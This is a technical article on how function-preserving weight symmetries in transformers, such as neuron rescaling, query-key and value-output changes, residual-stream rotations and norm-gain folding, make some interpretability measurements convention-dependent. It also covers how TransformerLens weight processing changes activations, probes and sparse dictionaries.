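# How normalization conventions decide what interpretability methods report about model internals

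## What a trained model leaves undetermined

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Some of those numbers are weights, the multipliers learned during training and fixed afterwards. The others are activations, the intermediate results that the network computes from its weights and a particular input. Findings typically concern one or the other. For example, a certain neuron might respond strongly to text about chess, or one component might have larger weights than its neighbours.

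Training pushes the weights toward settings that give good outputs, but many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. These sets can differ greatly in the quantities that researchers measure. Some findings therefore describe what the network computes, while others reflect which of the equivalent sets was saved.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as most interpretability work does, in terms of the residual stream. This is a vector at each token position that starts as a learned list of numbers representing the token. Each layer computes something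 from the vector and adds the result back, so the final vector is the initial one plus everything the layers added.

Before a layer uses the vector, a norm layer rescales it. The version called LayerNorm computes

$$\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta,$$

where $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The learned multipliers $\gamma$ are the gain, and $\beta$ is a learned bias. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

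An attention head moves information between positions using four matrices. The query matrix turns the residual vector at the current position into a shorter vector, the key matrix does the same for that position and all earlier ones, and the dot products between the query and the keys determine how much weight each position gets. The value matrix extracts the information the head carries over from those positions, and the output matrix maps it back into the residual stream. The head's behaviour depends on the four matrices only through two products, query with key and value with output, so the individual matrices can change without affecting behaviour as long as both products stay the same.

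The other main component of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the residual vector by its incoming weights, sums the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds its outgoing weight vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

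Researchers fit a separate sparse feature dictionary to a trained model's activations, hoping to find units that match recognisable concepts better than neurons do. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes this as $h \approx Fa$, where the activation vector $h$ is approximately a sum of feature directions (the columns of $F$), each multiplied by a strength from the list $a$. The dictionary is "sparse" because most strengths are zero for any given input, and it may contain many more features than $h$ has coordinates. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active features.

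### One neuron written two ways

Suppose a neuron has one input $x$, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. When $x=1$, the neuron's activation is 2 and it contributes 6 to the output. When $x=-1$, it contributes nothing.

Now replace the weights with 20 and 0.3. For $x=1$ the activation is 20, ten times what it was, and the contribution is still 6. For $x=-1$ it is still zero. The same holds for any input and any positive factor $c$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$:

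$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\,x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,x).$$

Any bias on the neuron must scale by the same factor. The factor must be positive, since a negative one would make the ReLU output zero for inputs that used to activate it.

So "this neuron fires strongly" has no meaning without a fixed scale. A neighbouring neuron with an activation of 5 on the same input would be the more active of the two in the first version and the less active in the second, and no experiment on the network's outputs could determine which version is right. In both versions, the original neuron is active for positive inputs and inactive for negative ones, and its activation at $x=3$ is three times its activation at $x=1$.

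In a layer of such neurons, each has its own free factor. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) applied random factors to a small trained network, and the outputs changed only by rounding error, around $10^{-17}$.

### Gauge freedom and canonical forms

The replacement of 2 and 3 by 20 and 0.3 is a function-preserving change: a rewriting of a model's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the condition as

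$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,x)\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }x,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $g$ for the change. "For all $x$" is a strong demand. A change that preserves the outputs on a test set but not elsewhere does not meet it. "For all $\theta$" means that the recipe works whatever values training arrived at, so one can read it off the architecture without looking at the weights. Two such changes in a row make a third, and each can be undone.

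A gauge freedom is a family of function-preserving changes, such as all positive rescalings of a neuron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) traces the word "gauge" to a 1918 physics theory by Hermann Weyl, in which comparing lengths required a conventional choice of measurement scale, or gauge, at every point of space and time. Electric potential is an older example of gauge freedom. James Clerk Maxwell described how charging the outside of a closed metal vessel raises the potential of everything inside without any observable effect on the contents, because only differences in potential have observable effects.

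Attention heads can be rescaled much as neurons can. Multiplying a head's query matrix by $c$ and dividing its key matrix by $c$ leaves their product unchanged. Kim (2026) writes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that "only the units used to measure the head have changed." The residual stream can also be rotated. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a trained transformer and added a compensating rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model's performance barely changed.

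*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) counts the independent directions in which one can move the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, without changing its function. Each of its 144 heads accounts for $2\times 64^2=8{,}192$ directions, and rotations of the residual stream account for another 293,761. The total is 1,473,409, about 1.3% of the number of parameters. The count excludes neuron rescaling, which GPT-2's activation function, smoother than ReLU, does not allow exactly. Although the total is small relative to the model, every head is affected, and a single free factor is enough to make a head's query matrix arbitrarily large or small.

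Equivalent forms describe the same model, so it helps to agree on one of them, called a canonical form, much as people write one half as 1/2 rather than 3/6. For ReLU neurons, Terin uses balanced weights, rescaling each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. If the incoming and outgoing lengths are $n_1$ and $n_2$, multiplying the incoming weights by $\sqrt{n_2/n_1}$ and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor makes both lengths $\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$. The example neuron gets two weights of $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.45$ whichever version one starts from, so two files that differ only by rescaling become identical.

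The neuron's activation of 2.45 at $x=1$ depends on the choice to balance the weights. An equally sound convention sets every incoming weight vector to length 1, which gives weights of 1 and 6 and an activation of 1. Balancing also leaves the order of the neurons in a layer undetermined, so a strict canonical form needs a rule for ordering them.

### Invariant, covariant, convention-dependent

Temperature scales raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which conversions they can undergo without loss of information, and claims about a network can be classified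 the same way.

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value in every equivalent form. Warming water from 30 to 60 °C raises its temperature twice as much as warming it from 30 to 45 °C, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit (54 degrees against 27). The example neuron's contribution to the output is also invariant.

A quantity is covariant if it changes with the coordinates by a known rule. A temperature reading is covariant because multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The neuron's activation is also covariant, since it grows by the factor $c$. So are gradients, which measure how much the output, or the training loss, changes per small change in a weight. Kim gives the general conversion rule for gradients. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to the incoming weight is 3 at $x=1$. After the rewriting it is 0.3, because the weight is now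 ten times larger and must change by ten times as much to have the same effect.

A reported result is convention-dependent if it changes when someone picks a different equivalent form. Two examples are "twice as hot" and "this neuron's activation is above 5". The table shows the example neuron in three equivalent forms, all at $x=1$.

| | Original | Rewritten | Balanced | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
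| Incoming weight | 2 | 20 | 2.45 | covariant |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.3 | 2.45 | covariant |
| Activation | 2 | 20 | 2.45 | covariant |
| Gradient for the incoming weight | 3 | 0.3 | 2.45 | covariant |
| Incoming weight × its gradient | 6 | 6 | 6 | invariant |
| Contribution to the output | 6 | 6 | 6 | invariant |
| Is the activation above 5? | no | yes | no | convention-dependent |

A covariant number is usable as long as its convention is reported with it. Anyone can convert "activation 2, with the incoming weight at 2" to another convention. Problems arise when a researcher drops the convention and compares the bare number with a threshold or with another neuron's number. Cain distinguishes only gauge-dependent from gauge-invariant quantities and recommends working either with invariants or in explicitly chosen canonical coordinates. Treating covariant quantities as a separate category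 is useful because reporting the scale makes many gauge-dependent quantities usable.

Whether a quantity is invariant also depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. The angle between two activation vectors stays the same under any rotation, but stretching one axis changes it. Cain's argument allows any invertible linear map, including stretching, which is correct when only a linear map uses the vector afterwards. In the residual stream, vectors pass through norm layers before they reach the linear maps, and these layers rule out most stretching. Calling a quantity invariant therefore requires knowing which changes the architecture permits.

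### Two meanings of "normalization"

Norm layers are part of the function that the model computes, so removing one changes the outputs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how to remove LayerNorm from trained models using fine-tuning, during which the remaining weights adapt. The result is a new model that behaves much like the old one.

In its other sense, normalization is a choice about how to write a function down or how to measure it. Balancing a neuron's weights is one such choice. Another is centering the unembedding, which means subtracting the average unembedding vector from every token's vector. For any given input, this shifts all logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. The documentation for *HookedTransformer*, which loads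 models into the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, describes centering as a step that changes the logits but not the log probabilities. Centering therefore preserves the function if its output is defined as the probabilities, but not if it is defined as the raw logits.

Both senses are involved in an operation called folding, which absorbs a norm layer's gain or bias into the weight matrix that follows. If the gain on a coordinate is 4 and the next matrix multiplies that coordinate by 0.5, folding sets the gain to 1 and the weight to 2. The layer still divides by the standard deviation, and the model computes the same function, but the weight is now 2 instead of the 0.5 in the published file. This happens routinely because the older loader in TransformerLens folds LayerNorm and centers weights by default. The loader recommended since version 3.0 keeps the published weights.

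Properties that depend on a model's written form can still carry information. Elhage and Olah's team found that in trained transformers a few residual-stream coordinates carry unusually large values, although the function does not need those particular coordinates. They suspect the cause is Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training. A statement about such a coordinate can then be true, and informative about training, without being true of the function. *Off-Axis, On Purpose (2026)* makes a stronger claim about models that differ only in their random starting point. It says part of the internal organization that researchers try to discover "is not a fact about the model", because the random seed determined it and a designer could have chosen differently. Under both positions, researchers still have to find out, for each kind of measurement, which statements about a model's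 internals remain true when only the way of writing the model changes.

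## Listing the changes an architecture allows and those that loading software makes

A transformer's architecture determines which changes to its weights preserve the function it computes, so we can list them component by component. In the formulas below, activation vectors are columns, so a matrix $W$ maps $x$ to $Wx$, and $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$.

### Attention heads

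Write $q=W_Qx+b_Q$ for a head's query and $k=W_Ky+b_K$ for a key, where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs at the two positions. The head uses only their dot product, so any invertible matrix $A$ gives a function-preserving change,

$$W_Q\to AW_Q,\quad b_Q\to Ab_Q,\quad W_K\to A^{-\top}W_K,\quad b_K\to A^{-\top}b_K,$$

because $(Aq)^\top(A^{-\top}k)=q^\top k$. Rescaling queries against keys is the special case $A=cI$, for which Kim writes out the bias terms too. The biases have to change along with the matrices, since scaling $W_Q$ alone would alter the balance between the constant part of the query and the part that depends on the input. In general $A$ also mixes the head's internal coordinates, so "the third query coordinate" of a head means nothing outside a particular weight file.

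The value and output matrices have a freedom of the same kind:

$$W_V\to BW_V,\quad b_V\to Bb_V,\quad W_O\to W_OB^{-1}.$$

Between these two matrices, the head only takes a weighted average of value vectors over positions, so applying $B^{-1}$ after the average undoes what $B$ did to each vector. For each GPT-2 head, the directions that van Nierop counts are the free entries of $A$ and $B$.

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the query-key freedom. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. For two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart, the dot product becomes $q^\top R_\Delta k$, where $R_\Delta$ contains all the pairwise rotations. A change of basis now has to satisfy

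$$A^\top R_\Delta A^{-\top}=R_\Delta\quad\text{for every distance }\Delta,$$

so $A^\top$ must commute with all of these rotations. A matrix that mixes two pairs turning at different speeds does not commute with them, and neither does one that stretches only one coordinate of a pair. What remains is a fixed rotation and a scale factor $r$ for each pair, with the key pair turned by the same angle and scaled by $1/r$. That makes two free numbers per pair, or $d_k$ in total for a head of width $d_k$. Wang and Wang, in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, give the same reduction, from $d_k^2$ to $d_k$. For a head of width 128 the count drops from 16,384 to 128. The value-output freedom stays whole, since RoPE does not touch the values.

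In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so they must also share the matrices $A$ and $B$. These matrices can be chosen separately for each group, but not for each query head within it.

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary too. Swapping heads 3 and 7, with all their matrices, changes only their numbering. With grouped-query attention, one can reorder whole groups, or the query heads inside a group.

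### Neurons and output scores

The neurons of an MLP layer can also be reordered, as long as each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. How they can be rescaled depends on the activation function. Zhao and colleagues give a rule for any function with $\sigma(cz)=c^{\alpha}\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$, under which multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c^\alpha$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. ReLU has $\alpha=1$. Squared ReLU has $\alpha=2$, so doubling its incoming weights requires dividing the outgoing ones by four.

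GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has no such exponent. It is $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It returns 0.84 at $z=1$ and 1.95 at $z=2$, whereas doubling the first output would give 1.68. $\Phi(z)$ changes with the scale of the input, so no constant factor on the outgoing weights can correct for that change at every input.

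Llama-style models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two incoming weight vectors, a gate $g_j$ and an "up" vector $u_j$, and one outgoing "down" vector $d_j$. The layer computes

$$\sum_j d_j\,\mathrm{Swish}(g_j^\top x)\,(u_j^\top x),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish resembles GELU, and the gate's scale is fixed for the same reason. The up vector, however, enters linearly, so replacing $u_j$ with $c\,u_j$ and $d_j$ with $d_j/c$ preserves the function for any nonzero $c$, including negative values. Setting $c=-1$ flips the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation on every input, so, unlike with a ReLU neuron, whether a feature makes the neuron fire positively or negatively depends on the weight file.

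Adding any vector $t$ to every token's unembedding vector leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every logit by the same amount, $t^\top x$, and softmax ignores a common shift. Centering the unembedding is one such change. Softmax also ignores common shifts in attention scores. In a model without RoPE, a key bias $b_K$ adds $q^\top b_K$ to the score of every position a given query looks at, so the bias could have any value without changing the attention weights. With RoPE, the added term depends on the distance between tokens, so it no longer cancels and the bias affects the attention weights.

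### Why the residual stream allows only rotations

Without a norm layer, any invertible map $D$ of the residual vector $x$ would do, as Cain shows, with $WD^{-1}$ replacing the reading matrix $W$. A norm layer in between changes the picture. Leaving gains aside, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (times a constant), so the new reading matrix $\tilde W$ would have to satisfy

$$\tilde W\,\frac{Dx}{\|Dx\|}=W\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde WDx=\frac{\|Dx\|}{\|x\|}\,Wx\quad\text{for all }x.$$

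The left side of the second equation is linear in $x$. The right side is $Wx$ times a stretch factor that may vary with the direction of $x$. If the reading matrices together respond to every direction, the two sides can be equal only if the stretch factor is a constant $c$. Then $D=cQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal map, and the reading matrix becomes $\tilde W=WQ^\top$.

A two-coordinate example shows how other maps fail. Suppose we stretch the first axis by 2 and halve the first column of $W$ to compensate. The output of $W$ is unchanged for the vector $(0,1)$. For $(1,0)$ it is half its former size, because the norm layer has already removed the stretch. For $(1,1)$ it is 63% of its former size. No single change to $W$ would restore the original output for all three vectors.

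The overall factor $c$ multiplies the embedding and every layer's output. It must be the same at every depth because each layer adds its output to an unaltered copy of the incoming vector. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) works out that a factor that varies with depth would need an extra multiplier on that copy, which a standard transformer does not have. For the same reason, all layers must share one rotation $Q$. In practice, norm layers also add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Scaling by $c$ is then exact only if $\epsilon$ is multiplied by $c^2$, while rotations are exact for any $\epsilon$.

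### What the gains leave and how folding restores the rest

Real norm layers have gains, stored as one number per coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which orthogonal maps are still allowed if the gains must stay in that format and the norm layer's output must rotate the same way as its input. The gains form a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. After a rotation $G$ of the residual stream, the norm layer would have to apply $G\,\Gamma\,G^\top$, which a list of gains can represent only if it is also diagonal.

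With gains of 1 and 2, a rotation by 45 degrees produces a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.5 off it. Two gains can't represent the off-diagonal entries. If both gains were 1.5, the rotation would leave the matrix unchanged. Only coordinates with equal gains can mix, and since every norm layer reads the same residual stream, the gains must be equal in every layer. Sweeney checked five public checkpoints, including Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama, and found individual norm layers with up to 345 tied coordinates, but no pair of coordinates tied in every layer. For these models, the orthogonal maps still allowed are exactly the signed permutations. Reordering coordinates reorders the gains, and flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its gain unchanged because the flip occurs both before and after the multiplication.

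LayerNorm allows fewer sign changes because it subtracts the mean. The vector $(1,2,3)$ has mean 2 and becomes $(-1,0,1)$. Flipping the first sign gives $(-1,2,3)$, with mean 1.33, which becomes $(-2.33,0.67,1.67)$, and no sign flips turn that back into $(-1,0,1)$. Flipping all the signs at once is allowed, provided the biases flip too, because the mean also flips. LayerNorm models therefore allow permutations and a single flip of all the signs. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, a logit moved by as much as 105.8, compared with at most 0.00013 for permitted changes in seven models.

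Folding removes the obstacle that the gains create. In the catalogue of freedoms, it belongs to a family of its own, since one can always multiply a gain by some nonzero factor and divide the matching column of every matrix that reads the norm layer's output by the same factor. Folding chooses the factors that make every gain equal to 1:

$$W\,\Gamma\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}=(W\Gamma)\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}.$$

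Here $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates. The gain matrix is now the identity, which every rotation leaves unchanged, so all orthogonal maps of the residual stream are allowed. Sweeney points out that SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for compressing language models, depend on folding the gains this way. The folded model still runs in ordinary RMSNorm code, since that code permits a gain of 1. Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Folding the last norm layer's gain into the unembedding makes the two matrices differ, so the new file has to store both.

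LayerNorm still places one restriction on rotations after folding. Subtracting the mean of a vector's coordinates removes its component along the all-ones direction $(1,\dots,1)$. The permitted rotations must therefore keep this direction fixed or reverse it, because otherwise LayerNorm would remove the wrong component. GPT-2 has 768 residual coordinates, so 767 dimensions remain free to rotate. This gives $767\times766/2=293{,}761$ independent rotations, which matches van Nierop's count.

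Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, two more kinds of weight change leave the model's output the same. The first adds any multiple of the all-ones vector to any weights that write to the residual stream, and it has no effect because every later LayerNorm discards that vector. The second adds the same constant to all of a neuron's folded incoming weights, and it has no effect because the normalised vector sums to zero. Van Nierop's total includes neither.

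To remove the restriction, we first subtract the mean from every embedding and from everything the layers write. The residual vector then has mean zero at every layer, so subtracting its mean again does nothing and its standard deviation equals its root mean square. This means we can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing any output. After that replacement, the architecture allows every orthogonal map. A rotation can move the unused direction elsewhere because nothing in the model treats the all-ones direction specially.

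| Component | Function-preserving change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices of a head | $A$ on one, $A^{-\top}$ on the other | with RoPE, only a rotation and a scale per coordinate pair |
| Value and output matrices of a head | $B$ on one, $B^{-1}$ on the other | shared within a group in grouped-query attention |
| Heads and neurons | any reordering | all attached weights move too |
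| ReLU neuron | incoming weights × $c$, outgoing ÷ $c$ | $c>0$; not available for GELU |
| SwiGLU neuron | up × $c$, down ÷ $c$ | $c\neq0$, gate unchanged |
| Unembedding | one vector added for all tokens | output means probabilities |
| Norm gain and the matrices after it | gain × $c$, matching columns ÷ $c$ | $c\neq0$ |
| Residual stream, gains kept | signed permutations (RMSNorm); permutations and one global sign (LayerNorm) | no coordinates with equal gains throughout |
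| Residual stream, gains folded | all orthogonal maps (RMSNorm); those preserving the all-ones direction (LayerNorm) | the same map at every layer |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | multiples of the all-ones vector added | LayerNorm only |

### Two theorems with different things held fixed

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the freedom of a standard attention layer with $h$ heads is exactly

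$$\big(GL(d_k)^h\times GL(d_v)^h\big)\rtimes S_h.$$

$GL(d_k)$ is the set of invertible $d_k\times d_k$ matrices. Each head has one such matrix for its queries and keys and another, of size $d_v$, for its values and outputs. $S_h$ is the set of reorderings of the heads. The theorem thus covers the changes $A$ and $B$ and reorderings of the heads, and it excludes any others, such as a change that ties a head's query-key part to its value-output part. For RoPE models, the factor $GL(d_k)$ reduces to one complex number per coordinate pair, which represents a rotation and a scale.

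The proof requires that the projection matrices have full rank and that inputs can, roughly, steer each head's attention. Without full rank, more weight changes would leave the model's output the same. For example, if one query coordinate were always zero, the weights behind the matching key coordinate could take any value. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that all the head matrices in GPT-2 small have full rank, although a few singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction, were close to zero.

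Wang and Wang extend the result to whole models by taking a product of one group per layer, and report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. By this count, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64, has 1,179,648 redundant dimensions, which matches van Nierop's total for GPT-2 without the rotations of the residual stream. A product of separate per-layer groups cannot contain those rotations because each one changes every layer together. The word "complete" is therefore accurate when the residual stream's coordinates are held fixed, but too strong if it covers every function-preserving change to a whole transformer.

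Sweeney's theorem instead covers changes to the coordinates of the residual stream that leave the queries, keys, values and neuron activations in each layer the same. It also requires the gains to stay explicit, so it allows only signed permutations, whereas folding the gains would allow all rotations. Sweeney states that the theorem does not cover every change that could leave a network's outputs the same. The full set of known freedoms combines both groups with the neuron and softmax changes.

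Even that combination may be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues define a list of symmetries as complete when any two weight settings that compute the same function are related by some member of the list. Such results exist for certain networks with tanh activations, but ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that no general recipe covers. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling or reordering turns one bias into the other. In Wang and Wang's experiments, the permitted changes preserved GPT-2's outputs and the forbidden ones caused large errors. This rules out the forbidden changes they tried, but the claim that no other symmetries exist depends on the proof and its conditions. An incomplete list is still useful for testing an interpretability result, because a result that changes under any known symmetry is convention-dependent.

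### What TransformerLens does to the weights

Some software rewrites a model's weights before a researcher looks at the model. Kim mentions compression pipelines that even out weight ranges between layers or shift scale from activations into weights. In interpretability research the main example is TransformerLens. It switched to a loader that keeps the published weights in April 2026, and according to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 4.0.0 removed the older loader in September 2026. With its default settings, the function `enable_compatibility_mode()` still reproduces the old behaviour. Researchers can therefore have used different weights in two studies of the same model without mentioning it.

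A model with three residual coordinates and LayerNorm is enough to follow the steps. Suppose a token's embedding is $(2,1,0)$ and a neuron with activation 1 adds its outgoing weights $(3,1,2)$. The residual vector is then $(5,2,2)$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get $(2,-1,-1)$ and divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt2$, to get about $(1.41,-0.71,-0.71)$. Let the gains be $(1,2,4)$ and the biases $(0,1,0)$, so the norm layer's output is $(1.41,-0.41,-2.83)$. A neuron in the next layer has incoming weights $(6,1,1)$ and no bias, and receives

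$$6(1.41)+1(-0.41)+1(-2.83)\approx5.24.$$

TransformerLens first folds the gains by multiplying each incoming weight by its gain, which gives $(6,2,4)$. It also folds the norm layer's biases by multiplying them by the original weights and adding the results, so the neuron's new bias is $6\cdot0+1\cdot1+1\cdot0=1$. If the published file has no bias for the next matrix, as in the attention layers of GPT-Neo, the software creates one to hold this contribution.

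Next it subtracts the mean of the folded incoming weights, which is 4, from each weight and gets $(2,-2,0)$. The normalised vector sums to zero, so this doesn't change the neuron's input, which is still $2(1.41)-2(-0.71)+1\approx5.24$.

Centering the writing weights applies the same idea to everything that adds to the residual stream. The embedding $(2,1,0)$ becomes $(1,0,-1)$, and the outgoing weights $(3,1,2)$ become $(1,-1,0)$. Their sum is now $(2,-1,-1)$, the vector that LayerNorm would have produced by subtracting the mean itself. In matrix notation, with $C=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ for the operation that subtracts the mean, Yamagiwa and colleagues write the three steps as

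$$W_{\text{in}}\to W_{\text{in}}\Gamma C,\qquad b_{\text{in}}\to W_{\text{in}}\beta+b_{\text{in}},\qquad W_{\text{out}}\to CW_{\text{out}},\quad b_{\text{out}}\to Cb_{\text{out}}.$$

| In the example | Published weights | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's outgoing weights | (3, 1, 2), length 3.74 | (1, −1, 0), length 1.41 |
| Residual vector | (5, 2, 2), length 5.74 | (2, −1, −1), length 2.45 |
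| Output of the norm layer | (1.41, −0.41, −2.83) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) |
| Second neuron's incoming weights | (6, 1, 1), length 6.16 | (2, −2, 0), length 2.83 |
| Second neuron's bias | 0 | 1 |
| What the second neuron receives | 5.24 | 5.24 |

The next step moves the value biases out of the attention heads. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a constant $b_V$ in every value vector always contributes the same vector $W_Ob_V$ to the layer's output, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation explains that this constant has nothing to do with the particular head. The software sets $b_V$ to zero and adds the sum of $W_Ob_V$ over all heads to the layer's output bias. If a head of width 1 has $b_V=2$ and output weights $(1,0,-1)$, the software moves the vector $(2,0,-2)$ from that head's recorded output to the layer's bias. This changes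 the measured contribution of the head to the residual stream, but not the contribution of the layer.

The remaining operation on attention is optional and off by default. It rewrites each head's matrices using the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation, the output matrix then preserves lengths, so a head's mixed value vector is as long as the head's contribution to the residual stream. The operation divides the stretch for queries and keys evenly between their two matrices. The result is a canonical form for the freedoms $A$ and $B$, up to signs when the stretch factors all differ. The query and key biases complicate this, so the software treats each one as the weight on an extra input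 that always equals 1.

By default the processing also centers the unembedding.

Across all these default steps, attention patterns and neuron activations keep their values. Keys and queries do too, although they divide differently between weights and biases. The recorded activations that change are the residual stream, the outputs of the norm layers, the value vectors, and the outputs of single heads. Nearly every weight norm changes. Centering the writing weights can shorten a neuron's outgoing vector but never lengthen it, and it reduces a vector such as $(3,3,3)$ to zero. A neuron with that vector looks strong in the published file but has no effect on anything downstream. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed form for studying the length of the residual vector. This is reasonable because centering removes a component that the model ignores,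 but the overall scale of the residual stream remains arbitrary. A length of 2.45 after centering is therefore no more absolute than 5.74 was before.

### When the steps are not exact

Centering the writing weights is valid only for LayerNorm. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so centering would change what the model computes. For example, RMSNorm turns the residual vector $(5,2,2)$ into $(1.51,0.60,0.60)$, but the centered version $(2,-1,-1)$ into $(1.41,-0.71,-0.71)$. TransformerLens therefore directs users to turn off centering and bias folding when they fold the gains of RMSNorm models. The basis chosen when decomposing queries and keys generally mixes coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates at different speeds, so that half of the operation would not preserve the function of a RoPE model.

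For the permitted steps, rounding is the remaining source of error. It is usually negligible, but mixture-of-experts models can amplify it. These models send each token to a few of several MLPs, called experts, so a rounding error that changes which expert is chosen also changes the computation applied to the token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute logit error for a half-precision test on the model Mixtral, and recommends skipping the processing if that matters. The TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing module* documentation describes benchmarks that switch on each step alone and in combination to find which one causes a problem.

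The compatibility guide advises against processing the weights when logits have to match the original Hugging Face model, and gives folding as the reason. But the formulas above show that folding changes the logits only through rounding. Centering the unembedding does change them, so a user who wants folded weights with the original logits can turn off only that step.

The processing overwrites the weights in memory, setting the gains to 1 and removing the means. Neither can be recovered from the processed weights, so the only way to restore the original weights is to reload the model.

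### Using a probe or dictionary on the other form

A probe is a small classifier, often a single weight vector $p$, that researchers train to detect some property from an activation vector $x$ through the score $p^\top x$. Suppose a probe trained on the centered residual stream has $p=(1,1,0)$. It scores the centered example vector $(2,-1,-1)$ at 1 and the published model's vector for the same token, $(5,2,2)$, at 7, even though both versions of the model compute the same function. The difference is always the mean of the published model's vector times the sum of the probe's entries, here $3\times2$. Because that mean varies from token to token, moving the threshold does not correct the difference.

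The centered training data never vary along the all-ones direction, so they don't determine the sum of the probe's entries. The error on the other form therefore depends on details of the fitting procedure, and would be zero if the procedure happened to produce entries that sum to zero.

This problem affects both the encoder and the decoder of a sparse dictionary. The encoder, which computes feature strengths, receives a shifted input, so features can switch on or off. The decoder was fitted to centered vectors and may not reproduce the mean. The missing mean then counts as reconstruction error, even though the model discards it. In the example, the mean component $(3,3,3)$ has length 5.20, more than twice the length of the centered vector the dictionary learned to reconstruct.

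A probe or dictionary trained on centered activations can be applied to the published model after subtracting each activation vector's own mean. There is no similar fix for applying a probe trained on the published model to centered activations, because the probe may rely on the mean, which centering removes.

The outputs of norm layers can be converted in either direction as long as no gain is zero. Multiplying the processed output by the gains and adding the biases gives the published model's output. Without the conversion, the third coordinate in the example is −2.83 in one form and −0.71 in the other, so a dictionary trained on one form and applied to the other would produce large errors for features that depend on that coordinate. A dictionary trained on neuron activations needs no conversion for any of the default processing steps.

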